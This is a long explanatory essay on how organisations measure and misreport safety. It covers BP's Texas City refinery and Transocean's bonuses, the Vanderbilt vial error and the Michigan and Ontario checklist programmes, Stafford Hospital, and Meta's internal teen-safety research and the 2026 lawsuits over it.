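Managers had long concentrated on workers' behaviour. In a 2001 presentation they attributed 90% of the refinery's injuries to unsafe acts, close to Heinrich's 88%. After the accidents of 2004 they introduced a "Just Culture" policy, but the head of the refinery also increased punishment to create a "culture of discipline". Employees told Telos that investigations were "too quick to stop at operator error".

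### What the Baker Panel found

In August 2005 the board urged BP to appoint an independent panel to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. BP agreed, and James Baker, a former US secretary of state, led the panel. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, visited the refineries, interviewed staff and managers, sent in technical experts and surveyed the workforce about process safety. It did not investigate the cause of the explosion or assign blame.

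The panel found serious weaknesses at all five refineries, but people could raise problems more freely at some than at others. Cherry Point, in Washington state, had a "very positive, open, and trusting environment", and Carson, in California, had a generally good one. At Texas City, Toledo and Whiting, BP had not established trust between managers and workers.

The panel accepted that BP had greatly improved personal safety, but criticized BP for mistaking this improvement for evidence that process safety was acceptable, which gave the company "a false sense of confidence". By the panel's account, BP's managers misled themselves as well as others.

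The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting and production pressure had impaired process safety at Texas City. The Baker Panel did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to cut costs. These findings can both be right because the board described the effect of the cuts, while the panel considered intent.

A fire at the Toledo refinery killed two workers in 2022. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published for the twentieth anniversary of the Texas City explosion, linked the two accidents.

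### Safety bonuses after Deepwater Horizon

The Baker Panel had urged other companies to learn from its findings. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon, a Transocean rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. They had come partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. That night oil and gas surged up from the well and exploded, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees.

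The next spring, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history", as measured by two safety statistics. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, reported that five executives received $898,282 in bonuses, a quarter of which depended on safety. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, asked Transocean to support its safety claim more fully. Transocean (2011) agreed to amend its annual report and supplied the figures in its *Form 10-K/A* (2011).

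| Year | Recordable injury rate | Deaths | Share of target bonus paid to top executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 2 | 87.4% |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 4 | 0% |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 9 | 44.8% |

Transocean's employees worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, or 202 blocks of 200,000 hours. A rate of 0.74 recordable injuries per 200,000 hours therefore means about 150 injuries. The nine deaths added 9 / 202, or less than 0.05, to the rate. Preventing nine minor injuries elsewhere in the fleet would have lowered it by the same amount.

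Earlier, in its report on 2009, Transocean had described its injury rate as its "best-ever" in the same sentence that disclosed four deaths. That year the directors who set executives' pay cancelled the whole bonus because of the deaths.

For 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, they cancelled only the half of the safety bonus that depended on the injury rate, as the chief executive had recommended. The other half depended on a score for how serious incidents could have been, and it paid out above target. As a result, safety as a whole paid 67.4% of its target. Safety carried a quarter of the weight, so it contributed about 17 of the bonus's 44.8 percentage points, or more than a third. The executives earned nothing for cash flow or new rigs, and the rest of their bonus came from installing a software system.

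These bonuses are an imperfect test of whether BP had learned from Texas City, because Transocean set them and the Baker Panel had studied refineries, not drilling. But they show that Transocean, the world's largest offshore driller, still judged its safety by injury rates after the worst accident in its history.

### What process safety measures would have shown

BP had learned the limits of injury rates before Texas City. After a series of accidents in 2000 at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, the British safety regulator told BP to track process safety separately. Companies can do this with leading indicators, which track whether protective work is getting done, such as inspecting pipes, testing alarms and completing promised repairs. They can also use lagging indicators, which count smaller failures that might precede a disaster, such as leaks or equipment running outside its safe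 limits.

Texas City already had much of this information, as figures from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board show.

| Measure | Result at Texas City |
|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | "Best ever", according to a presentation in July 2004 |
| Leaks and other releases | Rose from 399 a year in 2002 to 607 in 2004 |
| Process safety tasks completed | Fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90% |
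| Tasks set by process safety investigations | 33% complete at the end of 2004 |
| Startups in which liquid rose above the range of the tower's gauge | 15 of 19 between April 2000 and March 2005 |

Every measure in the table except the injury rate pointed to growing danger or neglected work, though none could have predicted the date of the explosion. When it announced its findings, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called for new safety indicators and for BP to add a process safety expert to its board of directors.

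Managers can manipulate process safety measures too. Completion rates are especially vulnerable, because someone can tick a box without doing the work. On the day of the explosion, a trainee at Texas City initialled startup steps on a supervisor's orders without knowing whether anyone had completed them. Leak counts depend on people reporting leaks, and BP had no database record of three of eight earlier releases from the stack that failed in 2005.

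Transocean's severity score was a serious attempt to measure more than injuries, since a heavy object dropped from a height scored points even if it hit nobody. But the managers responsible for a rig scored its incidents themselves, subject to company review. The scale also stopped at 30 points for an incident that could kill, whether it threatened one person or a whole crew. And Transocean had kept the score only since 2007, which weakens the claim of a "best year" in the company's history.

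One response is to keep process safety measures out of bonuses, so that nobody gains by falsifying them. In 2003 Texas City removed the completion rate for process safety tasks from its bonus formula, though for a different reason, and the rate fell. Its process safety manager linked the fall to the change. The completion rate alone cannot show whether people stopped doing the tasks or stopped falsely reporting them as done.

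Measures that come directly from equipment are harder to fake. The refinery's computers recorded every startup in which liquid rose above the gauge's range, whether or not an operator reported it. Someone still has to look at the records and have the authority to stop the unit.

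## How hospitals adopted the forms of safety culture without the practice

Medicine came late to the idea that accidents have organisational causes. *To Err Is Human* (2000), a report by the US Institute of Medicine, estimated that errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in the country's hospitals. It described health care as "decades behind other industries" in building safer systems and looked to aviation for lessons. Until the Second World War, people in aviation had mostly blamed accidents on individuals and tried to motivate them to be careful. That began to change during the war, when generals lost aircraft and pilots in accidents at home.

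Hospitals borrowed three tools in particular: error reporting, checklists and just culture. One model for error reporting was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. *How Safe Is Our Health Care System?*, a record kept by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, includes a NASA official's description of the system to health officials. Pilots and others report problems voluntarily to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. Hospital staff usually report problems to their own employer, which can dismiss them, so they need more reason to trust the system than pilots do.

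Just culture was supposed to build that trust. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked on aviation safety, set out the idea for health care in a 2001 primer, according to PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007). The primer distinguished human error, negligence, reckless conduct and knowing violations. Many hospitals use a version with a category between honest mistakes and recklessness, for people who take risks they do not recognise. Managers coach these people instead of punishing them.

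### The wrong vial at Vanderbilt

On 24 December 2017, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, admitted Charlene Murphey, 75, with bleeding in the brain. Two days later, alert and waiting for a scan, she asked for something to calm her because she was claustrophobic. A doctor ordered the sedative Versed, but a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, instead injected her with vecuronium, which paralyses the breathing muscles and leaves the patient conscious. Murphey died the next day.

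In the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), federal inspectors later reconstructed the error. CMS runs the public insurance programmes that pay for much of American hospital care.

1. A member of staff entered the order at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later.
2. Vaught went to an electronic dispensing cabinet and typed "VE". Versed is a brand name and the cabinet listed drugs by their generic names, so the sedative, midazolam, did not come up.
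3. She switched the cabinet to override, which lets nurses take a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders.
4. At 2:59 she took the first drug on the list, which was vecuronium.
5. She read the back of the vial to find out how much liquid to mix with the powder, but did not check the name. Versed comes as a liquid and needs no mixing.
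6. She gave the injection and left. Nobody monitored Murphey, and at 3:29 staff called an emergency team.

The pharmacist had approved the sedative ten minutes before Vaught took the wrong drug, so Vaught could probably have found it under its generic name without an override. She heard the emergency call and went back to help. When another nurse showed her the vial and told her what it was, she went straight to the doctors and said she had given vecuronium.

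She was equally frank with investigators. *Thinking Aloud*, an article from the American science advocacy group ACSH, reports that she admitted her unit was not short of staff, she was not overtired, a trainee had distracted her, and she should not have used the override because there was no emergency. Prosecutors counted ten errors.

### What the hospital reported, and to whom

Vanderbilt told Murphey's family that a medication error had probably affected her breathing, but it gave the county medical examiner a different account. Human Factors 101's *Is human error a crime?* (2022), a timeline by a safety specialist, records that the examiner's report attributed the death to natural complications of the bleeding and did not mention vecuronium. The examiner relied on the information the hospital had provided and did not investigate.

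The hospital also failed to report the error to state or federal regulators, as the law required, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. It dismissed Vaught on 3 January 2018 and reached a settlement that barred the family from discussing the death publicly. Regulators learned of the error only through an anonymous tip.

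The hospital did learn some lessons internally. A working group met from 19 January, and on 1 March, months before any inspector arrived, Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from the drugs that nurses could take by override. It left a similar drug, rocuronium, on the list because the group judged that doctors might need it too urgently to wait. But when inspectors interviewed staff that November, the hospital had still not introduced barcode scanning in radiology, which could have caught the mistake at the bedside.

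The inspectors found patients in "immediate jeopardy", which put the hospital's federal payments at risk. Hospital policy classed vecuronium as a high-alert drug, but neither that policy nor the one on giving medicines included instructions on how, or how often, to monitor a patient afterwards. CMS also concluded that the hospital had not thoroughly analysed all the causes of the death. One hospital official told the inspectors that staff had checked whether something was wrong with the cabinet, but that "in the end, there were so many things the nurse did".

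CMS accepted the hospital's correction plan on 29 November 2018 (Nashville Medical News, *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan*, 2018). Under the plan, nurses had to type "PARA" to find any paralyzing agent, so that nobody looking for Versed would come across one by accident. Most of the other measures were weaker. *Analysis of an Academic Medical Center's Corrective Action Plan* (Stolte, Siwy and colleagues, 2024) classed 76% of the measures as low-leverage, meaning they depended most on people remembering to do the right thing, 16% as medium and 8% as high.

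### Who was punished

In January 2019 state officials met to discuss the case. A state investigator, Ramona Smith, later testified that the health department believed Vanderbilt carried a "heavy burden of responsibility" for the death but could not discipline the hospital without proof of gross negligence. Smith's criminal investigation covered only Vaught. The health department had earlier closed its case against the nurse without action, but it reopened the case after prosecutors charged her, and the nursing board revoked her licence.

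In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, but acquitted her of the more serious charge, reckless homicide. The judge gave her three years' probation, after which the court would erase the conviction, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*. Murphey's son said his mother would not have wanted Vaught in prison, though his father wanted the maximum sentence.

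The prosecutors treated the override as a reckless act. Vaught had told the nursing board that a new records system was causing delays at Vanderbilt's drug cabinets, that overrides were part of daily work there, and that the hospital had told nurses to use them. Vanderbilt neither confirmed nor denied this. But a former colleague, testifying for the prosecution, said that all the hospital's nurses were having delays at the time and could use overrides to avoid them. *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, added that various nurses had used overrides for almost two dozen of Murphey's drugs in the days before her death.

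Her critics put more weight on the label. A contributor to ICD10monitor's *Experts Pile on the Case of Convicted Nurse* argued that nothing that day pressured Vaught to skip a step as basic as reading the label, and that just culture protects only people who make a minimal effort not to bypass safety mechanisms. The vial's cap also carried the words "WARNING: Paralyzing Agent".

ISMP replied that recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and that prosecutors had proved only that she ignored rules. Nurses elsewhere had overlooked the same warning on the cap. Some had typed "VE" for Versed and taken out vecuronium, as she did. In 2016, a year before Murphey died, the institute had published advice on storing these drugs safely.

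Those earlier cases are the best evidence for the defence because they show that other trained people made the same mistake. They explain the override and the choice of the wrong drug better than Vaught's failure to notice what the label said, since she studied the vial long enough to find the mixing instructions. The jury still rejected the charge of recklessness, so its verdict punished her for failing to see a risk. ISMP's version of just culture calls for consoling and coaching people who make that kind of error.

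Vaught reported her error within the hour, as staff are expected to do in a just culture, and prosecutors then used her admissions against her. Nursing organisations warned that the case would make nurses less open about mistakes, and the American Hospital Association also opposed criminal prosecution, according to *RaDonda Vaught gets 3 years probation for fatal medication error* in Becker's Hospital Review. The warning was a prediction, and the case produced no measurement of its effect on reporting. One travelling nurse told KFF Health News that she would stop using overrides for almost everything, even if that delayed care.

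### What Michigan did besides handing out a checklist

The most admired example of borrowed safety practice began in Michigan in October 2003. Doctors in intensive care often put a tube called a central line into a large vein, and bacteria that get in along it can cause a deadly bloodstream infection. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, set out to reduce these infections with five practices:

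- Wash hands.
- Cover the patient and the clinician fully with sterile barriers.
- Clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine.
- Avoid the vein in the groin if possible.
- Take out lines that the patient no longer needs.

A checklist reminded clinicians of these practices, but the programme also changed how units worked. Each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the programme, and put the necessary supplies on one cart. Colleagues stopped a clinician who skipped a step, except in an emergency. At the start, only 19% of hospitals included chlorhexidine in the kits their intensive care units used. The researchers wrote to chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 64% had it on the carts.

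In 103 units, the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient had a line in) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated a 66% reduction. Nearly half the units supplied no figures from before the programme, but the reduction was larger, at 85%, in the 53 that reported continuously from the beginning.

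The study had no comparison group, so infections might have been falling anyway. But in a later randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend.

### Why the English copy added so little

England's National Patient Safety Agency copied the programme in 2009 under the name Matching Michigan. Infections fell by 60% over two years, to almost exactly Michigan's rate. But units joined in four waves, so researchers could compare those in the programme with those still waiting, and infections fell just as fast in the waiting units. Rates of infections that patients had picked up outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell just as fast.

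To find out why, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which were taking part, and interviewed 98 staff. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013) found that the two programmes shared most of their components but differed in how they reached people.

| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A prestigious university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
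| Contact between units | Frequent conference calls and overnight meetings every six months | Two training events per wave; few people joined later calls |
| Who counted infections | The organisers asked for staff independent of the unit | Each unit decided |
| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days at the start | 7.7 | 3.7 in the first wave |
| At the end | 1.4 | 1.48 |

Of the 17 participating units, one transformed its practice because of the programme, five strengthened work they were already doing, and 11 changed little. Only eight understood that someone should go through the checklist while a doctor was inserting the line. Others thought it was a form to fill in afterwards, and two units consistently used it as intended. Three units distributed the staff survey on safety. Most units' safety teams existed in name only or worked poorly, and one met only by email.

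Old hierarchies also survived. A junior doctor described inserting lines wearing only gloves because a senior doctor insisted on it and could make the rest of the day miserable for anyone who objected. In Michigan, colleagues were supposed to stop a doctor who inserted a line this way.

English staff were making a real effort to control infections. The government had pressed them to do so for years, and the recommended practices had been national policy since 2007. The observers saw good hand-washing and routine use of chlorhexidine almost everywhere, including in the two units outside the programme. Many units followed the practices without adopting the new forms, and their staff resented a programme that seemed to ignore what they had achieved. In one unit, somebody crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

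This hurt units that still had room to improve. Some dismissed high infection rates as bad data, while others took low rates as proof that all was well, though they had not counted carefully enough to know. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) found that units in the same programme counted infections differently, mostly without intending to deceive. England later set up a standard national system for monitoring these infections.

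In the unit that changed most, the figures shocked staff because they had not known how high their infection rate was. A young senior doctor had nurses watch every insertion and encouraged them to interrupt. He began with experienced nurses, who would feel more confident interrupting. He and the other senior doctors let the nurses observe them too. The unit reported that its infections fell to zero.

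The ethnography is limited because its researchers visited each unit only briefly and did not audit its practice. One of them had also been the programme's senior clinical lead. The researchers pointed out that units waiting to join the programme knew about it and may have changed early, which would hide some of its effect. Nobody had observed Michigan's units in the same way, so the explanation of that programme's success is a reconstruction.

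### The surgical checklist in Ontario

Surgeons ran into a similar problem. In 2008 the World Health Organization issued a 19-item checklist for operating teams to go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. It includes the patient's identity, the site of the operation, allergies and whether any sponges are missing. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries, and deaths fell by nearly half.

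Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and they reported using it in almost every operation. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared results at 101 of the province's hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each one adopted it.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
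| Patients who died | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Patients with complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The figures were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist could have had a modest benefit that the study didn't detect. A benefit as large as the one Haynes and colleagues found would very likely have been detected in more than 200,000 operations.

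Lucian Leape, a surgeon and a founder of the patient safety movement, wrote in an editorial published with the study that the checklist had probably failed in Ontario because "it was not actually used". Teams can tick every box without having the conversation the checklist is meant to prompt, and hospitals required to report compliance have a reason to report it whether or not that conversation took place. Other defenders of the checklist thought three months was too short for surgical teams to change how they work together.

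Leape's explanation fits what observers saw in English intensive care, but nobody had watched a sample of Ontario's operations to check it. Without such observation, supporters can explain away any disappointing result by saying people did not really use the tool. The sceptics' explanation is also plausible, because the eight-hospital study had no control group and its teams knew researchers were watching them. Part of its dramatic result may have had nothing to do with the checklist.

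A later study in South Carolina gives Leape some support. Haynes and colleagues (2017) followed hospitals that could choose to join a programme introducing the checklist with training and coaching. In the 14 that completed it, deaths after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years, while in the state's other hospitals they rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. Because these 14 hospitals had chosen to join and had completed the programme, they may have been improving for other reasons as well. But Leape thought Ontario lacked enthusiasm, among other things, which a government cannot mandate.

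### Good ratings at Stafford

Sometimes the official measures themselves were only a formality. From 2005 to 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands lay in soiled sheets and went without help eating or drinking. Receptionists with no medical training decided which emergency patients were most urgent. In 2006 the trust that ran the hospital set out to save £10 million, and it cut more than 150 posts.

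During the same period, the trust was applying for foundation status, which brought more independence and was reserved by the government for well-run hospitals. The regulator responsible for finances and governance granted it in February 2008. Within weeks, a different regulator began investigating the hospital's high death rates. The annual ratings had relied heavily on the trust's own declarations that it met national standards.

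The public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis reported in February 2013 that the trust's board had put finances and targets ahead of care, and that the bodies overseeing the trust had trusted favourable information more readily than warnings. One target required emergency departments to deal with nearly all patients within four hours. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the trust's emergency department, testified that senior nurses expected staff to falsify waiting times to meet it. She had filed dozens of incident reports about poor care, and colleagues threatened her for speaking up.

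Stafford thus had a reporting system, and at least one nurse brave enough to use it, but managers did not act on what she wrote. England's health service now asks its staff every year about both raising concerns and how their organisation responds. In the 2024 survey, published in March 2025, about seven in ten said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but fewer than six in ten were confident that their organisation would address them.

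## How social media companies' public assurances differed from their internal research

Social media companies can study harm more easily than hospitals or refineries can, because they can survey and experiment on millions of users. They seldom publish the results, so outsiders can rarely compare executives' assurances with the company's own research. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the main exception, because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave tens of thousands of pages of its internal documents to the US authorities and the Wall Street Journal in 2021. Lawsuits have since made many more public.

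### Instagram and teenage girls

In March 2021 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a congressional committee that, according to research the company had seen, using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health. In May the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". In August two senators asked Facebook for its own research on the subject. In its six-page reply, the company included none of its studies and said it knew of no expert consensus on how much screen time was too much.

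Haugen's documents showed that Facebook had studied Instagram's effects on teenagers for at least two years. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls* (2021), the Journal's article on the documents, quoted a 2019 slide by company researchers that said, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". In March 2020, the researchers reported that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

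The company's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021). She pointed out that the figure covered only girls who already had body image problems. Of those girls, 32% said Instagram made things worse, 22% said it made them better, and the rest noticed no difference. Girls who struggled with each of the other 11 problems in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Some of the leaked research relied on only 40 teenagers.

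Among teenagers in the documents who had had suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced them to Instagram. The company similarly pointed out that these teenagers made up about 1% of all those surveyed.

These corrections are fair and show how a leaked slide can mislead, but they do less to defend what executives had said in public. Raychoudhury relied on the same survey as evidence that Instagram relieved loneliness, and teenagers' opinions cannot prove that any more than they can prove Instagram caused their distress. Small percentages can also mean many people. The Journal reported that about 22 million American teenagers used Instagram each day, so 1% would be 220,000. Zuckerberg's statement was true, since he had said only that social apps could help, but he left out the girls who said Instagram made them feel worse.

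The company's researchers tested hiding the number of likes on posts and told Zuckerberg in 2020 that it had not changed overall measures of well-being. The company introduced the change anyway in May 2021, as an option, after senior executives argued that it would make the company look good. It also kept planning a version of Instagram for children under 13 and paused that work only after the Journal's article appeared.

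### Unwanted contact with teenagers

In July 2021 Instagram announced that new users under 16 would start with private accounts, which strangers cannot see without permission. It said private accounts were the best way to stop young people from hearing from adults they did not know.

In 2019, Meta's researchers recommended private accounts for all teenagers, according to a brief that school districts and other plaintiffs filed in federal court and that became public in November 2025. Meta asked its growth team to study the idea, and by 2020 the team had estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it made the change. The brief also cited an internal estimate that private accounts would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day. The policy announced in 2021 left teenagers' existing public accounts as they were. Meta began switching those accounts to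 private in September 2024, when it launched Teen Accounts, a package of default protections.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to Instagram as a consultant, helped run a large survey of its users in 2021. About 13% of respondents aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days. On 5 October, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, Béjar emailed the results to Zuckerberg and other executives.

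Meta's public reports were more reassuring than its internal research because they measured the share of views that went to content breaking its rules. In late 2021, Meta put that share at 0.05% to 0.06% for bullying and harassment on Instagram. Even a rate that low can affect most users. At 0.05%, a hypothetical teenager who sees 1,000 posts a day would see an average of 3.5 such posts a week. The measure also leaves out sexual advances in private messages.

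Meta answered, correctly, that surveys of users' experiences and counts of rule-breaking content measure different things, and that neither disproves the other. But the company could have published both, and it regularly published only the counts, which gave the smaller number.

### The seventeenth violation

Meta's published rules prohibited sexual solicitation and human trafficking. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, a former head of safety and well-being at Instagram, testified under oath that when she joined in 2020, she learned that an account could violate the rules on prostitution and sexual solicitation 16 times before Meta suspended it on the 17th. She called the threshold very high by any standard in the industry.

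Moderators and software make mistakes, so a platform has reason not to ban people after a single report. But users who read the rules could not have known that the company would tolerate so many violations of this kind. Meta said that it now removes such accounts immediately and that the brief relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". The plaintiffs' lawyers did choose which passages to quote, but Meta's reply disputed the brief's portrayal of the company more than it disputed the old threshold.

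### Tests of the teen safety tools

By 2025 Meta was answering criticism mainly by pointing to the safety tools it had built. For *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), Béjar, academics at New York University and Northeastern University, and several campaign groups identified 53 safety features for teenagers on Instagram from Meta's announcements and tested the 47 they could. They set up accounts posing as teenagers and as adults and tried to do what each tool was supposed to prevent.

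| Result | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worked as described | 8 | 17% |
| Reduced harm, with limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Ineffective or no longer available | 30 | 64% |

A block on searches for eating disorder content failed when testers slightly changed the spelling. A filter meant to catch bullying let through plainly abusive messages. The tools that worked included a mode that silences notifications at night and a requirement that parents approve changes to a child's settings.

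Meta said the report misrepresented how its tools worked and how families used them. It said teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Meta gave no figures in that reply, but its claim is compatible with the tests, because a filter that a determined tester can get round may still reduce what an ordinary teenager sees. The grading was also strict, since the bottom category included some tools that Meta had replaced or merged. Several of the testers were campaigning against Meta, though anyone with a few phones could have repeated their tests.

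Meta had announced many more protections for teenagers than they could rely on. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that child safety experts and some former employees had long called the features little more than window dressing.

### What the juries decided

American law shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs focused on how the companies designed their apps and what executives had said about them. The table covers four of the main cases that went to trial in 2026. Tennessee was also trying a case against Meta in state court in early August, and joined the settlement Meta reached with other states later that month.

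| Case | What the court had to decide | Result | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20-year-old woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Whether the companies were negligent, and whether that was a substantial factor in harming her | March: $3 million in damages and $3 million in punitive damages | Meta has appealed; Google, which owns YouTube, said it would |
| New Mexico against Meta, on child safety | Whether Meta misled the public and exploited children's inexperience; later, whether it had created a public nuisance | March: $375 million from a jury; August: $567 million from a judge | Meta said it would appeal both |
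| Four states against Meta, Oakland | Whether Meta misled the public about its apps' risks and illegally collected children's data | August: settlement during the trial | Approved |
| New Mexico against Meta, on Facebook's privacy and content claims | Whether Facebook's public statements were wilfully deceptive | September: liable; October: $25 billion penalty | Meta has signalled an appeal; the judge has yet to rule on changes to its conduct |

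Meta responded that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", as quoted in ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). That could be true without contradicting the verdict, because the Los Angeles jury had to find that social media was a substantial factor in the woman's problems, not the only cause. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

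The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that jurors in the New Mexico child safety case agreed Meta had made false or misleading statements and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. They counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. The judge later found that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay had contributed to depression, self-harm and eating disorders, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Meta said it had been open about the difficulty of finding harmful content and people who misuse its platforms.

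The state's second case, which did not concern teenagers, produced the clearest findings on what Meta knew when it made its promises. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that the jury found 26 wilful lies, on subjects including privacy, hate speech and misinformation. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) describes the judge's reasons for the penalty. Facebook had kept making promises after its employees warned that it could not keep them. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data through an app, Facebook promised to tell users when apps misused their information, but it notified users about two apps out of thousands.

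Few cases meet the skeptics' harder test as well as this one, because the court found that Meta's practice departed from its statements and that the company had been told so. Meta's lawyers objected that the state never showed that any New Mexican had seen the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. That objection bears on the size of the penalty but has little to do with whether the company meant what it said.

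The penalty may be overturned or reduced on appeal. The judge started from about 43.9 million violations, which at $5,000 each came to nearly $219.5 billion, and cut the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Meta had asked for no more than $3.45 billion and argued that a massive fine would be unconstitutional. The state's attorney general expects an appeal to take three or four years.

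Most of the other plaintiffs chosen for early trials settled or dropped their claims. The second Los Angeles trial involved two teenagers who had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with one of them days before the trial and with the other during jury selection, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported that the last defendant, Snapchat's parent company, settled on 2 November. The first school district chosen for a federal trial also settled with all four companies, and Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, expected the next such trial in January 2027. Thousands of cases remain. Settlements pay plaintiffs sooner, but they mean that no jury decides what the companies knew.

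### What Meta agreed to, and what it can still say

Meta reached the largest settlement a week into the Oakland trial, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication that compared the court documents with the public announcements, valued it at $12.2 billion to $17.2 billion over ten years. The higher figure is about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta denied any liability.

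The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes to the apps, including a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and an independent auditor. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, although this had produced no overall improvement in its own tests.

The agreement bars Meta from making misleading claims about how well its teen safety features work. This term concerns safety statements most directly, but it is also among the hardest to enforce. It covers only statements made after the agreement took effect, and the auditor, who will check most of the other promises, will not check this one. A majority of a six-member committee of state attorneys general must consent before anyone can enforce it, and Meta then gets 30 days' notice and a chance to propose a correction.

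### Passing responsibility to parents and users

Instagram's parent company can shift responsibility for harm to a teenager onto the family without accusing anyone, by offering a control that the family could have used. It can do this because its teenage users are customers or the children of customers, whereas a nuclear operator who makes a mistake is an employee of the plant.

Instagram's terms of service set a minimum age of 13, but for years the company relied largely on the age that users typed in. A child who lied had broken the rules. US states alleged that between early 2019 and mid-2023 Meta received more than 1.1 million reports of Instagram users under 13 and closed only a fraction of the accounts. Meta has argued that checking ages is a problem for the whole industry, and wants app stores to verify age and get parents' approval. This could work better than relying on a typed birthday,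 but it would also move the duty to check ages and get approval to Apple, Google and parents.

Parental supervision has a similar weakness. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had supervision switched on by the end of 2022, and that few of their parents had changed any settings. The Los Angeles jury heard about a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, in which researchers from Meta and the University of Chicago found little connection between what parents did and how well teenagers controlled their own use. A survey cannot show that supervision is useless, since parents may supervise most closely when a child is already struggling. But Meta had reason to doubt that parents could fix the problem while presenting parental tools as a main part of its answer.

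Kroll and colleagues criticise AI developers for shifting the control of risk to users in this way, and AI companies have also pointed to users' conduct after harm. Some users do ignore reasonable warnings, and parents do have responsibilities, but it matters more who can prevent the harm most easily. Meta can change a default for every teenager at once, while each parent has to find the setting, understand it and persuade their teenager to accept it.

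The August settlement moves some of this work back to Meta. Limits apply unless a parent lifts them, and Meta must treat an account as a teenager's if it has not assessed the user's age within 14 days, whatever birthday the user gave. But messaging and videos of 22 minutes or longer do not count towards the two-hour limit.

### Why a company might stop looking

On the day of Haugen's testimony, Zuckerberg wrote that if critics attack organisations for studying their effects on the world, they teach companies that it is safer not to look. In an email three weeks earlier, which surfaced in the New Mexico child safety case, he had wondered whether Meta should change its approach to research on social issues. He observed that Apple did not seem to study such issues and that this had worked well for it.

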